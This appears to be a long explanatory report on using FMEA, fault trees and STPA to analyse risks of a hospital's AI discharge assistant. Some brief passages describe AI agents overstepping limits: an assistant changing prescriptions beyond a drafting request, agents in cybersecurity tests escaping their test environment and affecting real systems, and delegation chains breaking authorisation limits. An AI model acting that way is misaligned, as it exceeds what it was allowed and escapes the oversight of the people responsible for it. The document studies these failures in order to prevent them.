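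OpenAI's latest revision deserves more scrutiny because of its timing. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A rewrite at that point could make the rules stricter or looser, and judging the same model under both texts would show which. The hospital can apply the same test whenever it changes its tolerance by reporting its results against both the old and new versions.

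## Listing failure modes with FMEA

With a tolerance in place, the hospital needs to know how the discharge assistant could exceed it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working that out before anything goes wrong. A team divides a system into parts and asks how each could fail. It records each failure in a row of a table, with the causes, the consequences and how somebody might notice. The team then uses the table to decide what to fix and what to test.

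The US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949 in MIL-P-1629, a procedure that sorted failures by their consequences for safety and for the system's success, according to Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced two military standards from the 1970s. Commercial industries also adopted FMEA, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. SAE International, an engineering standards body, still maintains a recommended practice for the method, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, with an edition from May 2026.

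### The procedure

The team first decides where the analysis starts and stops. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA to the development of image generators, split the work into three scopes, and its lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each. For the discharge assistant (whose details and figures are invented throughout), a sensible scope runs from when ward staff request a draft until the patient has the approved sheet.

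Next, the team maps the process and writes down what each part is supposed to do. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (2021), a study at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, each team member sketched the dispensing process alone before the team merged the sketches. This is worth copying because the sketches often differ where staff disagree about how the work is done.

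A failure mode is a way that a system can fail to perform a function, so the team can find candidates by listing several ways each function could fail. QAI's quick-reference guide *FMEA* (1997) prompts teams to consider full, partial, intermittent and excess function. For example, the part of the discharge assistant that fetches the patient's current medication list could fetch nothing, fetch half the list, work only on some days or add another patient's medicines. The team should also consider that the list could be complete but a day old.

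Causes, failure modes and effects are easy to mix up because they form a chain. Younus and colleagues reproduce a car industry handbook's example of an electric window. A small plastic body bends, so the window motor's switching system sometimes connects the wrong coils and the motor turns too slowly. The wrong connection is the failure mode for an engineer studying the switching system, but a cause for one studying the whole motor. A team avoids this confusion by settling on the level of detail before it starts.

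For the outdated list, the cause might be that the assistant reads an overnight copy of the records. The effect might be that a patient keeps taking a blood thinner that a doctor stopped that morning because of bleeding. The team then records the existing controls, meaning anything that already prevents the failure, and how the failure would be detected. In this example, the team has little to record for either. The pharmacist reviews the draft, but it will look correct if the pharmacist's screen shows the same overnight copy.

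The team then rates the row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Each score should have a definition. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from under 0.01% to over 5%, and a detection scale that runs from less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the failure to more than 1 in 5. Other industries use different definitions, so scores from different organisations are rarely comparable. For example, a fault in one draft out of eight would get the top occurrence score on this medical scale but an 8 on the car industry's.

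Finally, the team assigns an action to a named person with a deadline, and rates the row again once it is complete. The hospital could have software block drafting when the medication list is older than the latest change to the patient's prescriptions. If tests confirm that this works, the occurrence score falls. The severity score normally stays the same, because the blood thinner is as dangerous as before. The new check also needs its own row, since it could fail by blocking every draft.

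### What changes for an AI system

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) is an early example of using FMEA in internal audits of AI systems. Its audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. FMEA begins in the mapping stage so that the auditors can decide which risks to test first. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary products. For a tool that screens families for child abuse, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. For a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, the failures are much milder, but they mainly affect people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people.

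The parts of an AI system are harder to list than those of a pump, and records of how each part failed in the past are harder to find. Pan and colleagues describe a deployed system as a combination of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and connections to other systems, so a table with a single row for "the model" would leave out most of it. For the discharge assistant, the parts include the prompt, the reference material it retrieves, any notes it keeps between drafts, its permission to open records, and the pharmacist.

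An AI component can also fail even when no part of it has broken. The same model might write a correct dose for one patient and a wrong one for the next. Because a new model has little failure history, the team's initial occurrence scores are mostly guesses. The team should replace them with measured failure rates as soon as it has them.

Re-rating is also harder. Raji and colleagues point out that AI systems entangle their data sources, so developers can't isolate the effect of an improvement. If the hospital rewrites the prompt to make the assistant mention food more often, the doses may change too. The team therefore has to recheck the rows it didn't mean to affect, whereas it could re-rate a single row after replacing a valve in a pump.

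### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels. The last three cover AI agents and so work as a taxonomy of agent failures.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example for the discharge assistant (invented) | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, retrieval or software gives a bad result | The model makes up a dose | Check each dose against a source |
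| 2. Operational loop | The system picks the wrong tool, trusts old memory, skips a check or fails to stop | The laboratory connection times out and the assistant drafts anyway | Software that enforces the order of steps |
| 3. Agentic conduct | An action breaks rules on authorisation, privacy, honesty or oversight | The assistant changes a prescription when staff asked only for a draft | Read-only access to the record |
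| 4. Network and governance | Errors spread between agents, or nobody supervises the whole | A second AI checker, built on the same model, approves the same wrong dose | A check that doesn't depend on that model |

Levels 2 and 3 overlap. For Pan and colleagues, level 2 covers whether the system followed its rules for checking and stopping, and level 3 covers whether its actions stayed within its permissions. One incident can span all four levels. In recent cybersecurity tests, agents found a route out of the test environment, continued past its boundary and affected real systems, while the people running the tests supervised them too loosely.

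The level 4 example matters for any team that plans to have one AI check another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the assistant and an AI checker both missed the same 1 in 100 dosing errors, 1 in 100 would still get past both. A team that multiplied the two rates would wrongly expect 1 in 10,000.

Pan and colleagues turn the levels into an AI-FMEA, a table of 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signals and controls. Several will be familiar to users of language models, such as unsupported statements, overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes in wording. Others are specific to agents, such as "zombie memory", which is stored information that the system keeps using after it has gone out of date. Its warning signal is the same unsupported statement recurring, and the controls include letting old entries expire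 and rejecting ones that contradict newer evidence. Causes of unsafe actions include vague instructions and excessive permissions. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account.

The table is a good list of prompts, but a finished FMEA also needs effects and ratings, which depend on how an organisation uses the system. The table also has no row for the human reviewer. Pan and colleagues discuss automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, only as a condition that affects whether people catch other failures. The hospital relies on its pharmacists to stop 90% of serious errors, so its FMEA needs a separate row for "the pharmacist approves the draft without reading it", with causes and actions.

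A team with an early prototype would do well to work in a different order, starting with the rows about connections between parts, because faults there can hide other faults. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an unfinished auditing system 220 times on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. The system's parts fitted together so badly that the monitors couldn't distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. This was one system with known defects, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

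### FMEA for the development pipeline

A team can also analyse how developers made the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, adapts process FMEA, the version that manufacturers use for production lines. The "parts" are 11 steps of machine learning, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from the live model.

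Schmitt and colleagues supply a template that lists possible failures and known remedies for each step. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of more failures. In the training data preparation step, for example, "missing" leads the team to consider poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The remedy is a standard cleaning procedure. In the deployment step, the model may keep learning from live data and pick up something wrong that no one has checked. The recommended remedy is to switch this learning off.

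Developers already know most of these remedies, as the paper acknowledges, but they tend to apply them one at a time when performance drops. Going through every step in advance is more likely to reveal, for example, that a validation set isn't independent of the training data. However, a team using a filled-in template can accept rows that don't make sense. One row in the paper's list pairs delays in importing data with checks on data quality, which would not reduce the delays.

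The 2025 paper left demonstrating the method's benefits to future work. A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards of the whole system, and another step for constructing the correct answers or rewards that the model learns from. It also introduces rating scales designed for machine learning, because the traditional scales had proved ambiguous.

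The supplier is responsible for most of this analysis, and the hospital can ask to see it. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, it needs to do the analysis itself. In both cases, the assistant in use still needs an FMEA, because the 11 steps don't include prompts, retrieval or the pharmacist.

### The risk priority number and its faults

A team may end up with hundreds of rows. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) found published analyses of radiosurgery with anything from 86 to 409 failure modes. The traditional way to rank them is the risk priority number (RPN):

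RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The score can run from 1 to 1,000. Here are three rows for the discharge assistant, with invented ratings:

| Failure mode | Possible effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in milligrams instead of micrograms | Fatal overdose | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| No advice to take a medicine with food | Nausea | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
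| Outdated medication list | Patient keeps taking a drug the doctor stopped | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |

The outdated list ranks first, which seems right, but the missing food advice ranks above the overdose, which could kill someone. Some teams act only on failure modes that score above a cut-off, such as the 100 in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026). With that cut-off, the hospital would do nothing about the overdose.

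The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. If death scores 10 for severity and nausea scores 4, death is worse, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad. Shebl and colleagues explain that multiplying such scores is therefore mathematically invalid, even if the product looks precise.

The occurrence scores have the same problem, and here the distortion can be calculated. On the car industry scale reproduced in iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a 5 means 1 failure in 400 and a 2 means 1 in 150,000. At 100,000 drafts a year, the assistant would omit food advice 250 times a year and make the unit error about twice every three years. The omission is 375 times as common, but the RPN treats it as 2.5 times as common. The RPN therefore understates how frequent the omission is and doesn't capture how much worse the overdose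 is. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out.

Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, describe other oddities. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, because the rest aren't products of three whole numbers up to 10. Many RPNs can arise in several ways, and 60 can come from 24 combinations of ratings. The unit error has the same RPN of 60 as a failure rated 1 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which might be a harmless formatting fault in half of all drafts. A small change in one rating can also affect the RPN too much. If one pharmacist persuades the team to raise the unit error's occurrence rating from 2 to 3, its RPN rises to 90 and it ranks above the food advice.

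A sample FMEA from VMIA, a public insurer in the Australian state of Victoria, contains a similar case. One row is about entering the wrong dose into an intravenous pump. Severity is rated 10, the maximum, but occurrence is rated 1 and detection 3, so the RPN is 30 and the recommended action is "None". The existing control is software that rejects doses outside a set range. That may be a good control, but it can't stop a dose that is within the range but wrong for the patient.

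### Putting severity first

In 2019, the American and German car industry associations AIAG and VDA introduced a replacement called Action Priority. The team still gives the same three ratings but looks them up in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection, and sorts each row into High, Medium or Low. The team must act on a High row, should act on a Medium one and may act on a Low one.

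Rangel, Studinski and colleagues compared the two systems in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026). Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario rated 63 ways in which radiotherapy could go wrong. In the main analysis, Action Priority selected 7 for attention. The traditional method, which counted the top quarter of RPNs plus everything with a severity of at least 8, selected the same 7 and 23 more. It also took over twice as long.

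A shorter list is better only if the failures it omits don't need attention. Sixteen of the 23 extra failures had a severity of 8 or 9, and Action Priority rated all of them Low because the physicists thought them rare or easy to detect. The discharge assistant's unit error also has low occurrence and detection scores, so it could easily be rated Low too. Action Priority gives severity more weight, but it doesn't guarantee that a potentially fatal failure gets attention.

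Rangel and colleagues also suggest that Action Priority is less sensitive to disagreement between raters, but their results are mixed. Action Priority selected 8 failures when they used average scores and 38 when they used the highest score any rater gave. The traditional method's count rose only from 24 to 30, though its quota of a quarter limits how much this number can change.

The hospital would be safer if it added a rule to either system that every row with a severity of 8 or more gets an action, or a written reason for having none, signed by someone outside the project. QAI's guide similarly starts with severities of 9 and 10, tries to eliminate the causes, and treats better detection as the last option. For the unit error, ordinary software could compare each dose and unit with the permitted range in the hospital's drug dictionary. This check is cheap and doesn't depend on a tired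 pharmacist noticing one abbreviation.

None of the three ratings covers how many people a failure affects. Rangel and colleagues propose adding a fourth for this, because a badly configured radiotherapy machine harms every patient it treats until someone notices. Boston and colleagues already include it, rating failures by severity, probability and scope. The hospital should also rate scope, because a model update that changes how the assistant writes units could affect hundreds of drafts in a day, while a typing mistake in one record affects one.

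### How well raters agree

Two teams analysing the same system can find different failures. In 2009, two teams of staff from the same English hospital trust separately analysed how their hospitals used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They reached different conclusions about the failures and their severity, according to a summary by AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research.

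Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' findings with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, and staff don't report everything, but it is hard to excuse missing the most commonly reported problem in the hospital's own database. The discharge assistant's team should read the incident reports before its first meeting.

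The physicists in Rangel and colleagues' study found it easiest to agree on severity and occurrence, but still disagreed about detection after discussing it. Part of the early disagreement came from vague descriptions, and scores converged when the group rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios. For example, "the assistant hallucinates" is too vague to rate, but two pharmacists can picture "the assistant gives a dose for a drug that isn't in its reference material" in the same way.

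People also agree more on broad risk groups than on exact scores. In an abstract from the *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a radiotherapy team divided 81 process steps into high, intermediate and low risk by RPN. After discussion, the team wanted to move only ten to a different group. It was reviewing its own results, which makes agreement easier, but the scores are probably not precise enough to support more than three groups.

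Averaging can hide useful disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy* (2025), the highest RPN from any one rater was 320, but the highest average was 207. If one pharmacist rates a failure far above everyone else, they may have misunderstood it, or they may be the only one who has seen it happen. The hospital should have people score separately and keep those scores, so an assessor can see where the team disagreed and why it settled on its final number.

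### Drafting an FMEA with a language model

FMEA can take more time than hospital staff have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months, completed 8, and dropped 7 because they lacked time. Teams in this position may want a language model to write the first draft of the analysis.

Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested whether language models could find more failure modes in a system that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the system twice, and one of those analyses had listed 290 failure modes. Team members then asked four models for more. The models produced 190 candidates, of which the team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that were new and usable.

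The three failure modes that the experts rated highest all involved how people use the software. Users might skip a quality check because they assume the software has done it, leave the responsibility to a colleague, or never appoint anyone to check the outlines the software draws on a scan. All three could also happen with the discharge assistant. For example, a pharmacist who believes the software has already checked the doses may not check them again.

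The study shows that models can add to a list that experts thought was finished. But because no fresh group of experts spent the same time on the task, we can't tell whether models are better than people at finding failures. The models' ratings were much less useful. Their average RPN was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the gap may exist because the team kept the higher score when it merged duplicates. The four models included ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models might rate differently.

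Models can also work from engineering diagrams. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports 92% accuracy in identifying and classifying the parts and signals in car system diagrams, and 70–90% in rating failures, measured against an expert's answers. Poor diagrams made the results much worse, and the models couldn't reliably devise new ways to detect a failure. Experts' ratings differ a lot, so the 70–90% figure is hard to interpret.

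The hospital's team should write its own list before it looks at a model's, because the model's suggestions may limit what the team considers. It can then use the model to look for failure modes it missed, and leave the ratings to people who know the ward. If the discharge assistant runs on the same model, the hospital should use a different model for the analysis, since a model may miss the same kinds of errors in an analysis that it makes in a draft.

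### Signs of a poor FMEA

SAE International's standard *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* states that the result of the process is better designs, "not forms or databases that are filled out". But Younus and colleagues report that organisations often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. An assessor can therefore start with the actions column. If the analysis led to no changes in the discharge assistant, either the design was already excellent or the team did the analysis only for compliance.

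The ratings after each action can also reveal scoring errors. A severity score that drops because the hospital added a pharmacist check is almost certainly wrong, since the check affects detection. A score that drops when nobody has done anything is a worse error. In a correction to their handbook, the car industry associations state that if no action is taken, the risk doesn't change and the Action Priority doesn't fall (AIAG & VDA, 2020).

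An assessor should also compare the table with the hospital's other documents. If the FMEA treats pharmacists as almost certain to catch every error while the tolerance calculation assumes they miss 10%, at least one of them is wrong. If the supplier has replaced the model twice since the date on the table, the table describes a system that no longer exists. The number of rows proves little, because a team can reach 400 by writing the same failure in different words. The assessor can learn more by picking ten past medication errors and checking how many appear in the table.

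The team should also define a test for each serious failure mode that could prove its rating wrong. FMEA can still miss harm that arises while every part works as designed, because it starts from parts that fail.

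## Finding failures that arise between parts of the system

Pan and colleagues describe a kind of accident that an FMEA can miss. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. No part has broken. The search tool returned a genuine document, the model passed on its contents, and the technician followed the instructions. The accident happened because nobody was responsible for checking whether the procedure was still in force.

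The discharge assistant, whose details are again invented, could fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital lowers the maximum dose of a painkiller for patients over 75 and adds the new guideline without removing the old one. The assistant retrieves the old guideline and drafts the old dose, and the pharmacist, who has approved that dose for years, approves it again.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works back from one harmful event, called the top event, to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. That study also used event trees, which run forward from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safeguard.

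The team writes the top event at the top of the page, asks what could directly cause it, and joins the causes with a gate. An AND gate means all the causes must occur, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The team repeats this for each cause until it reaches events whose probability it can measure or estimate.

For the discharge assistant, the top event is "a serious dosing error reaches a patient". A small tree might look like this:

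- A serious dosing error reaches a patient (OR)
  - An error in the draft gets through (AND)
    - The draft contains a serious error: 1 in 1,000
    - The pharmacist misses it: 1 in 10
  - The pharmacist introduces a serious error while editing a good draft: 1 in 50,000

If the two events under the AND gate are independent, the team multiplies their probabilities:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

That is 10 errors a year, exactly the hospital's limit. Under the OR gate, the team adds the probabilities of the two routes and subtracts the chance that both occur at once, which is negligible here. Editing errors add 2 a year, bringing the total to 12, which exceeds the limit. The earlier tolerance calculation left out editing errors because it counted only errors that began in the draft.

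The tree is useful even without numbers. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: a draft error together with a missed check, and an editing error on its own. The editing error is rare but deserves attention because no safeguard follows it.

### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication depends on the pharmacist being no more likely to miss the assistant's errors than the 10% figure implies. Without that assumption, the rule is:

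P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss, given that error)

Suppose the assistant's serious errors all look plausible, and pharmacists miss plausible errors 40% of the time. The rate of missed serious errors is then 1/1,000 × 4/10 = 4/10,000, or 40 a year, four times the limit. To meet the limit without better checking, the assistant would have to make no more than one serious error in 4,000 drafts.

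The 10% could be wrong even if the hospital measured it carefully. A common way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors in drafts and count how many the pharmacists find. If the planted errors are mostly tenfold overdoses, the measured rate may not apply to other kinds of errors.

The catch rate can also change when the assistant improves. Say the assistant produces 100 seriously flawed drafts a year. Of these, 79 have obvious errors, and pharmacists miss 2% of them. The other 21 look plausible, and pharmacists miss 40%. Altogether they miss about 10, so the overall figure of 10% is correct. A new model then eliminates 60 of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones. A team that still assumed a 10% miss rate would expect 4 of the remaining 40 errors to reach patients, but about 9 would. The catch rate has fallen from 90% to 78%, although the pharmacists are just as careful as before.

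Safeguards can also fail from the same cause. If the assistant and the pharmacist's screen use the same outdated medication list, the AND gate gives no protection, because a single error triggers both of its inputs. Teams can find these cases by looking for anything that appears in more than one branch of the tree, such as a database, a reference book, a model or a period of heavy workload.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Touzet and colleagues make a similar criticism of published attempts to quantify AI risk. Modelers assume independence partly because accounting for how each pair of parameters might be related takes a lot of work. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. The hospital can avoid some of this work by having a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of approved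 drafts against the live record. This measures the errors that get past both the assistant and the first pharmacist, so it doesn't require an assumption about how the two are related.

### Systems with several agents

Dependence becomes harder to trace when several AI agents share the work. The hospital might have one agent read the record, another choose the doses, a third write the instructions and a fourth check them. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage with no new information only reprocesses what the earlier stages had, and may lose details in the handoff. If the first agent shortens a kidney test result to "reduced function", the second can't tell whether the usual dose is slightly too high or dangerous.

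The arrangement of the agents affects how they fail. Agents in a chain lose evidence as they repeatedly summarise it. When everything passes through a coordinator, its mistakes can affect every other agent. When every agent talks to every other, the group can reach a false consensus. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which longer delegation chains in some centralised systems completed more tasks but broke their authorisation limits more often. A team that measured only completed tasks would have judged the longer chains to be better.

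Agents should therefore pass on the original text along with any summary, and software should check each important action against the permission a person originally gave. A checking agent is worth adding if it consults a source the other agents haven't used, such as the hospital's drug dictionary. If it only rereads the draft, it may make people more confident in the draft without catching many more errors.

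### STPA in four steps

A fault tree still depends on somebody thinking of the right causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps a team find them by having the team ask who or what controls each part of the system and how that control could be inadequate. It grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who proposed in the early 2000s that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the four steps of STPA.

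**Losses and hazards.** The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the hospital, the losses are a patient being seriously harmed by a medicine and a patient going without a medicine they need. One hazard is that a patient goes home with an approved sheet containing a serious dosing error. Another is that a patient goes home with no sheet, so an assistant that blocks every draft would not solve the problem. The team can restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "no patient may leave without a sheet." *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for advanced AI.

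The team draws a diagram of the control structure, which shows the controllers and what they control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Control actions run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The hospital managers are at the top and set the pharmacists' workload. The pharmacists approve, correct or reject the assistant's drafts. The assistant chooses which records to open and writes the doses. Managers get daily feedback on how quickly patients leave but none on errors that patients discover at home, and this gap is itself a finding.

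The official hierarchy of control may not match the real one. Rismani and colleagues studied a sepsis warning system for premature babies that was meant only to advise doctors. They noted that if a hospital made the system mandatory, it would constrain the doctors' decisions and effectively become a controller. The same could happen with the discharge assistant if pharmacists could approve a draft with one click but had to write a justification for every change.

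The team identifies unsafe control actions by considering four ways each control action could go wrong: it isn't taken when needed, it is taken when doing so causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or continues too long.

The team then develops causal scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen. Typical causes are missing feedback, a poor decision rule, or a controller's incorrect model of what it controls. Each scenario should lead to a requirement.

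| Controller | Unsafe control action (invented) | Type | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Drafts a dose before the day's kidney results arrive | Too early | The software handles a missing result as a normal one | Hold the draft until the result arrives |
| Assistant | Omits an instruction to stop an old medicine | Not taken | The doctor's decision is only in a handwritten note | Doctors enter every stop order in the medication list |
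| Pharmacist | Approves a plausible wrong dose | Causes a hazard | The screen shows the same outdated list as the draft | The screen reads the live record |
| Pharmacist | Stops checking after finding one error | Stopped too soon | The queue is growing | Confirm each high-risk medicine separately |
| Managers | Raise the hourly target | Causes a hazard | Reports show faster discharges but no missed errors | Measure the catch rate at the new pace first |
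| Managers | Keep a winter workload into spring | Continued too long | Nobody set an end date | Temporary targets expire automatically |

The fifth row shows what STPA can add. The hospital has about 274 drafts a day. Reviewing them takes about 14 pharmacist-hours at 20 drafts an hour, and about 7 at 40. The managers double the target because the pharmacists seem to be coping, and everyone meets it. The catch rate falls to 80%, which doubles the number of serious errors that reach patients. In an FMEA, this would probably appear as a pharmacist failing to notice an error, and the hospital might respond with more training. In the STPA, the unsafe action is the managers' decision to double the target, and the remedy is a limit on the workload.

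STPA is a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, and doesn't estimate probabilities. The hospital can use it to identify the workload as dangerous, but not to predict whether that workload will cause 12 errors a year or 20.

### Turning the findings into rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use an adapted form of STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. All three tools work correctly, and the harm comes from using them together.

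Doshi and colleagues start with what each person affected would value, and turn the user's privacy into a requirement that emails leave out private details. They then make the requirement precise enough for a computer by specifying that event details must be hidden from anyone not attending and that no email may contain data its recipient may not see. Software outside the agent checks each tool call before it runs, and can block the call, require another call to follow it, allow it, or ask the user.

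They tested the idea on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, an automated search quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none within the limited range of sequences it explored, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They hadn't yet built the software to enforce the rules in a live agent. The guarantee also depends on the data being labelled correctly, so the rules wouldn't protect a private appointment labelled "public".

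The hospital could use a rule of this kind. If a doctor changed a prescription after the pharmacist had approved the sheet, the printer would not print the sheet until a pharmacist reviewed it again. The rule would work whatever the reason for the change, including reasons nobody has thought of.

### What studies of AI systems have found

The most direct comparison of FMEA and STPA on AI is *Beyond the ML Model*, by Rismani and colleagues (2023). They applied both methods to three stages of an image generator's life: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and an artist using the product. They drew on interviews with 8 developers and evaluators and on workshops with 15 artists. FMEA produced 47 failure modes (22, 14 and 11 for the three stages), and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9).

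Both methods found badly designed filters, including one that might discard new English words used by particular social groups, but STPA's list also included problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use, or the product team might never see the results from the output filter. The same lead author conducted all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to another. The authors also say that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering and that the lists were illustrative.

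In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners liked the structure of both methods, but they expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and wanted evidence that it worked before adopting it. One research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system. This is a serious obstacle because STPA depends on such a model.

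*From Silos to Systems* later applied STPA to the sepsis warning system, an insulin-dosing system and an image generator. Most of the method transferred well, but the analysis revealed a type of scenario that traditional STPA rarely considers, in which a system's abilities change through retraining, updates or wider use without matching changes to its safeguards. A new model may therefore need a fresh analysis even if it scores better than the old one.

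The closest study to the hospital's situation is Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp's *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026). They examined a clinician working with diagnostic AI and derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 causal scenarios from just five control actions. The unsafe actions include accepting the system's diagnosis without checking it and dismissing its advice altogether. The hospital should look for both, because a pharmacist who distrusts the assistant may wrongly change a good draft.

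Their proposed safeguard is less convincing. It warns the clinician when different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis disagree. On 40 images of skin lesions, the areas that two methods highlighted as important had an average overlap of only 0.13, and Hagiwara and colleagues count anything up to 0.4 as low agreement. Most images would therefore trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon ignore it. The study didn't test whether the warning changed clinicians' decisions.

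*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a process that other hospitals could copy. A team of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses, did the analysis and asked oncologists and therapists for comments. They started before the clinic treated its first patient on the system and continued through the first year, so they could correct the analysis as they gained experience.

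*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with a version that also covers how developers build the model. The extended version found more hazards, causes and remedies, but was slower and more complex. Teams may want a language model to help, but this creates other hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to language-model tools for hazard analysis and found, for example, that a tool could email a report that still contained unresolved errors.

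These studies provide reasonable evidence that STPA finds problems between people and teams, but much weaker evidence on how many it misses. None of them measured whether it reduced accidents.

### Incident databases

The team can also look for causes in public records of AI failures, which may include some it would not have imagined. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A hospital could ask what would happen if its own assistant's instructions contradicted official guidance, and who would notice. The team can take 20 or 30 recorded incidents and check whether each has an equivalent in its control structure.

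The databases can't supply the probabilities for a fault tree because they rarely record how often people used the system. The system with fewer reports may have the higher incident rate, as with the self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes but don't calculate rates from them.

Even with usage figures, the reports would be a biased sample. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers publicise successes more than failures, that reports leave out technical detail, and that it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from a person's. In the hospital's case, an error plausible enough to get past a pharmacist may also get past the patient and the local doctor, and then nobody would report it.

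### Failures that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume a team can describe a system's failures in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a pump, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that it is much less reasonable for modern AI, which engineers can't divide into components with known failure rates. Its behaviour may also change with each release, and it can pursue a goal in ways its designers never considered. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error.

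Wisakanto and colleagues respond by adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI. The nuclear and aerospace industries use this method to combine the likelihood of each accident sequence with its severity. Their assessors work through the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than starting from a list of familiar failures. They trace paths from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

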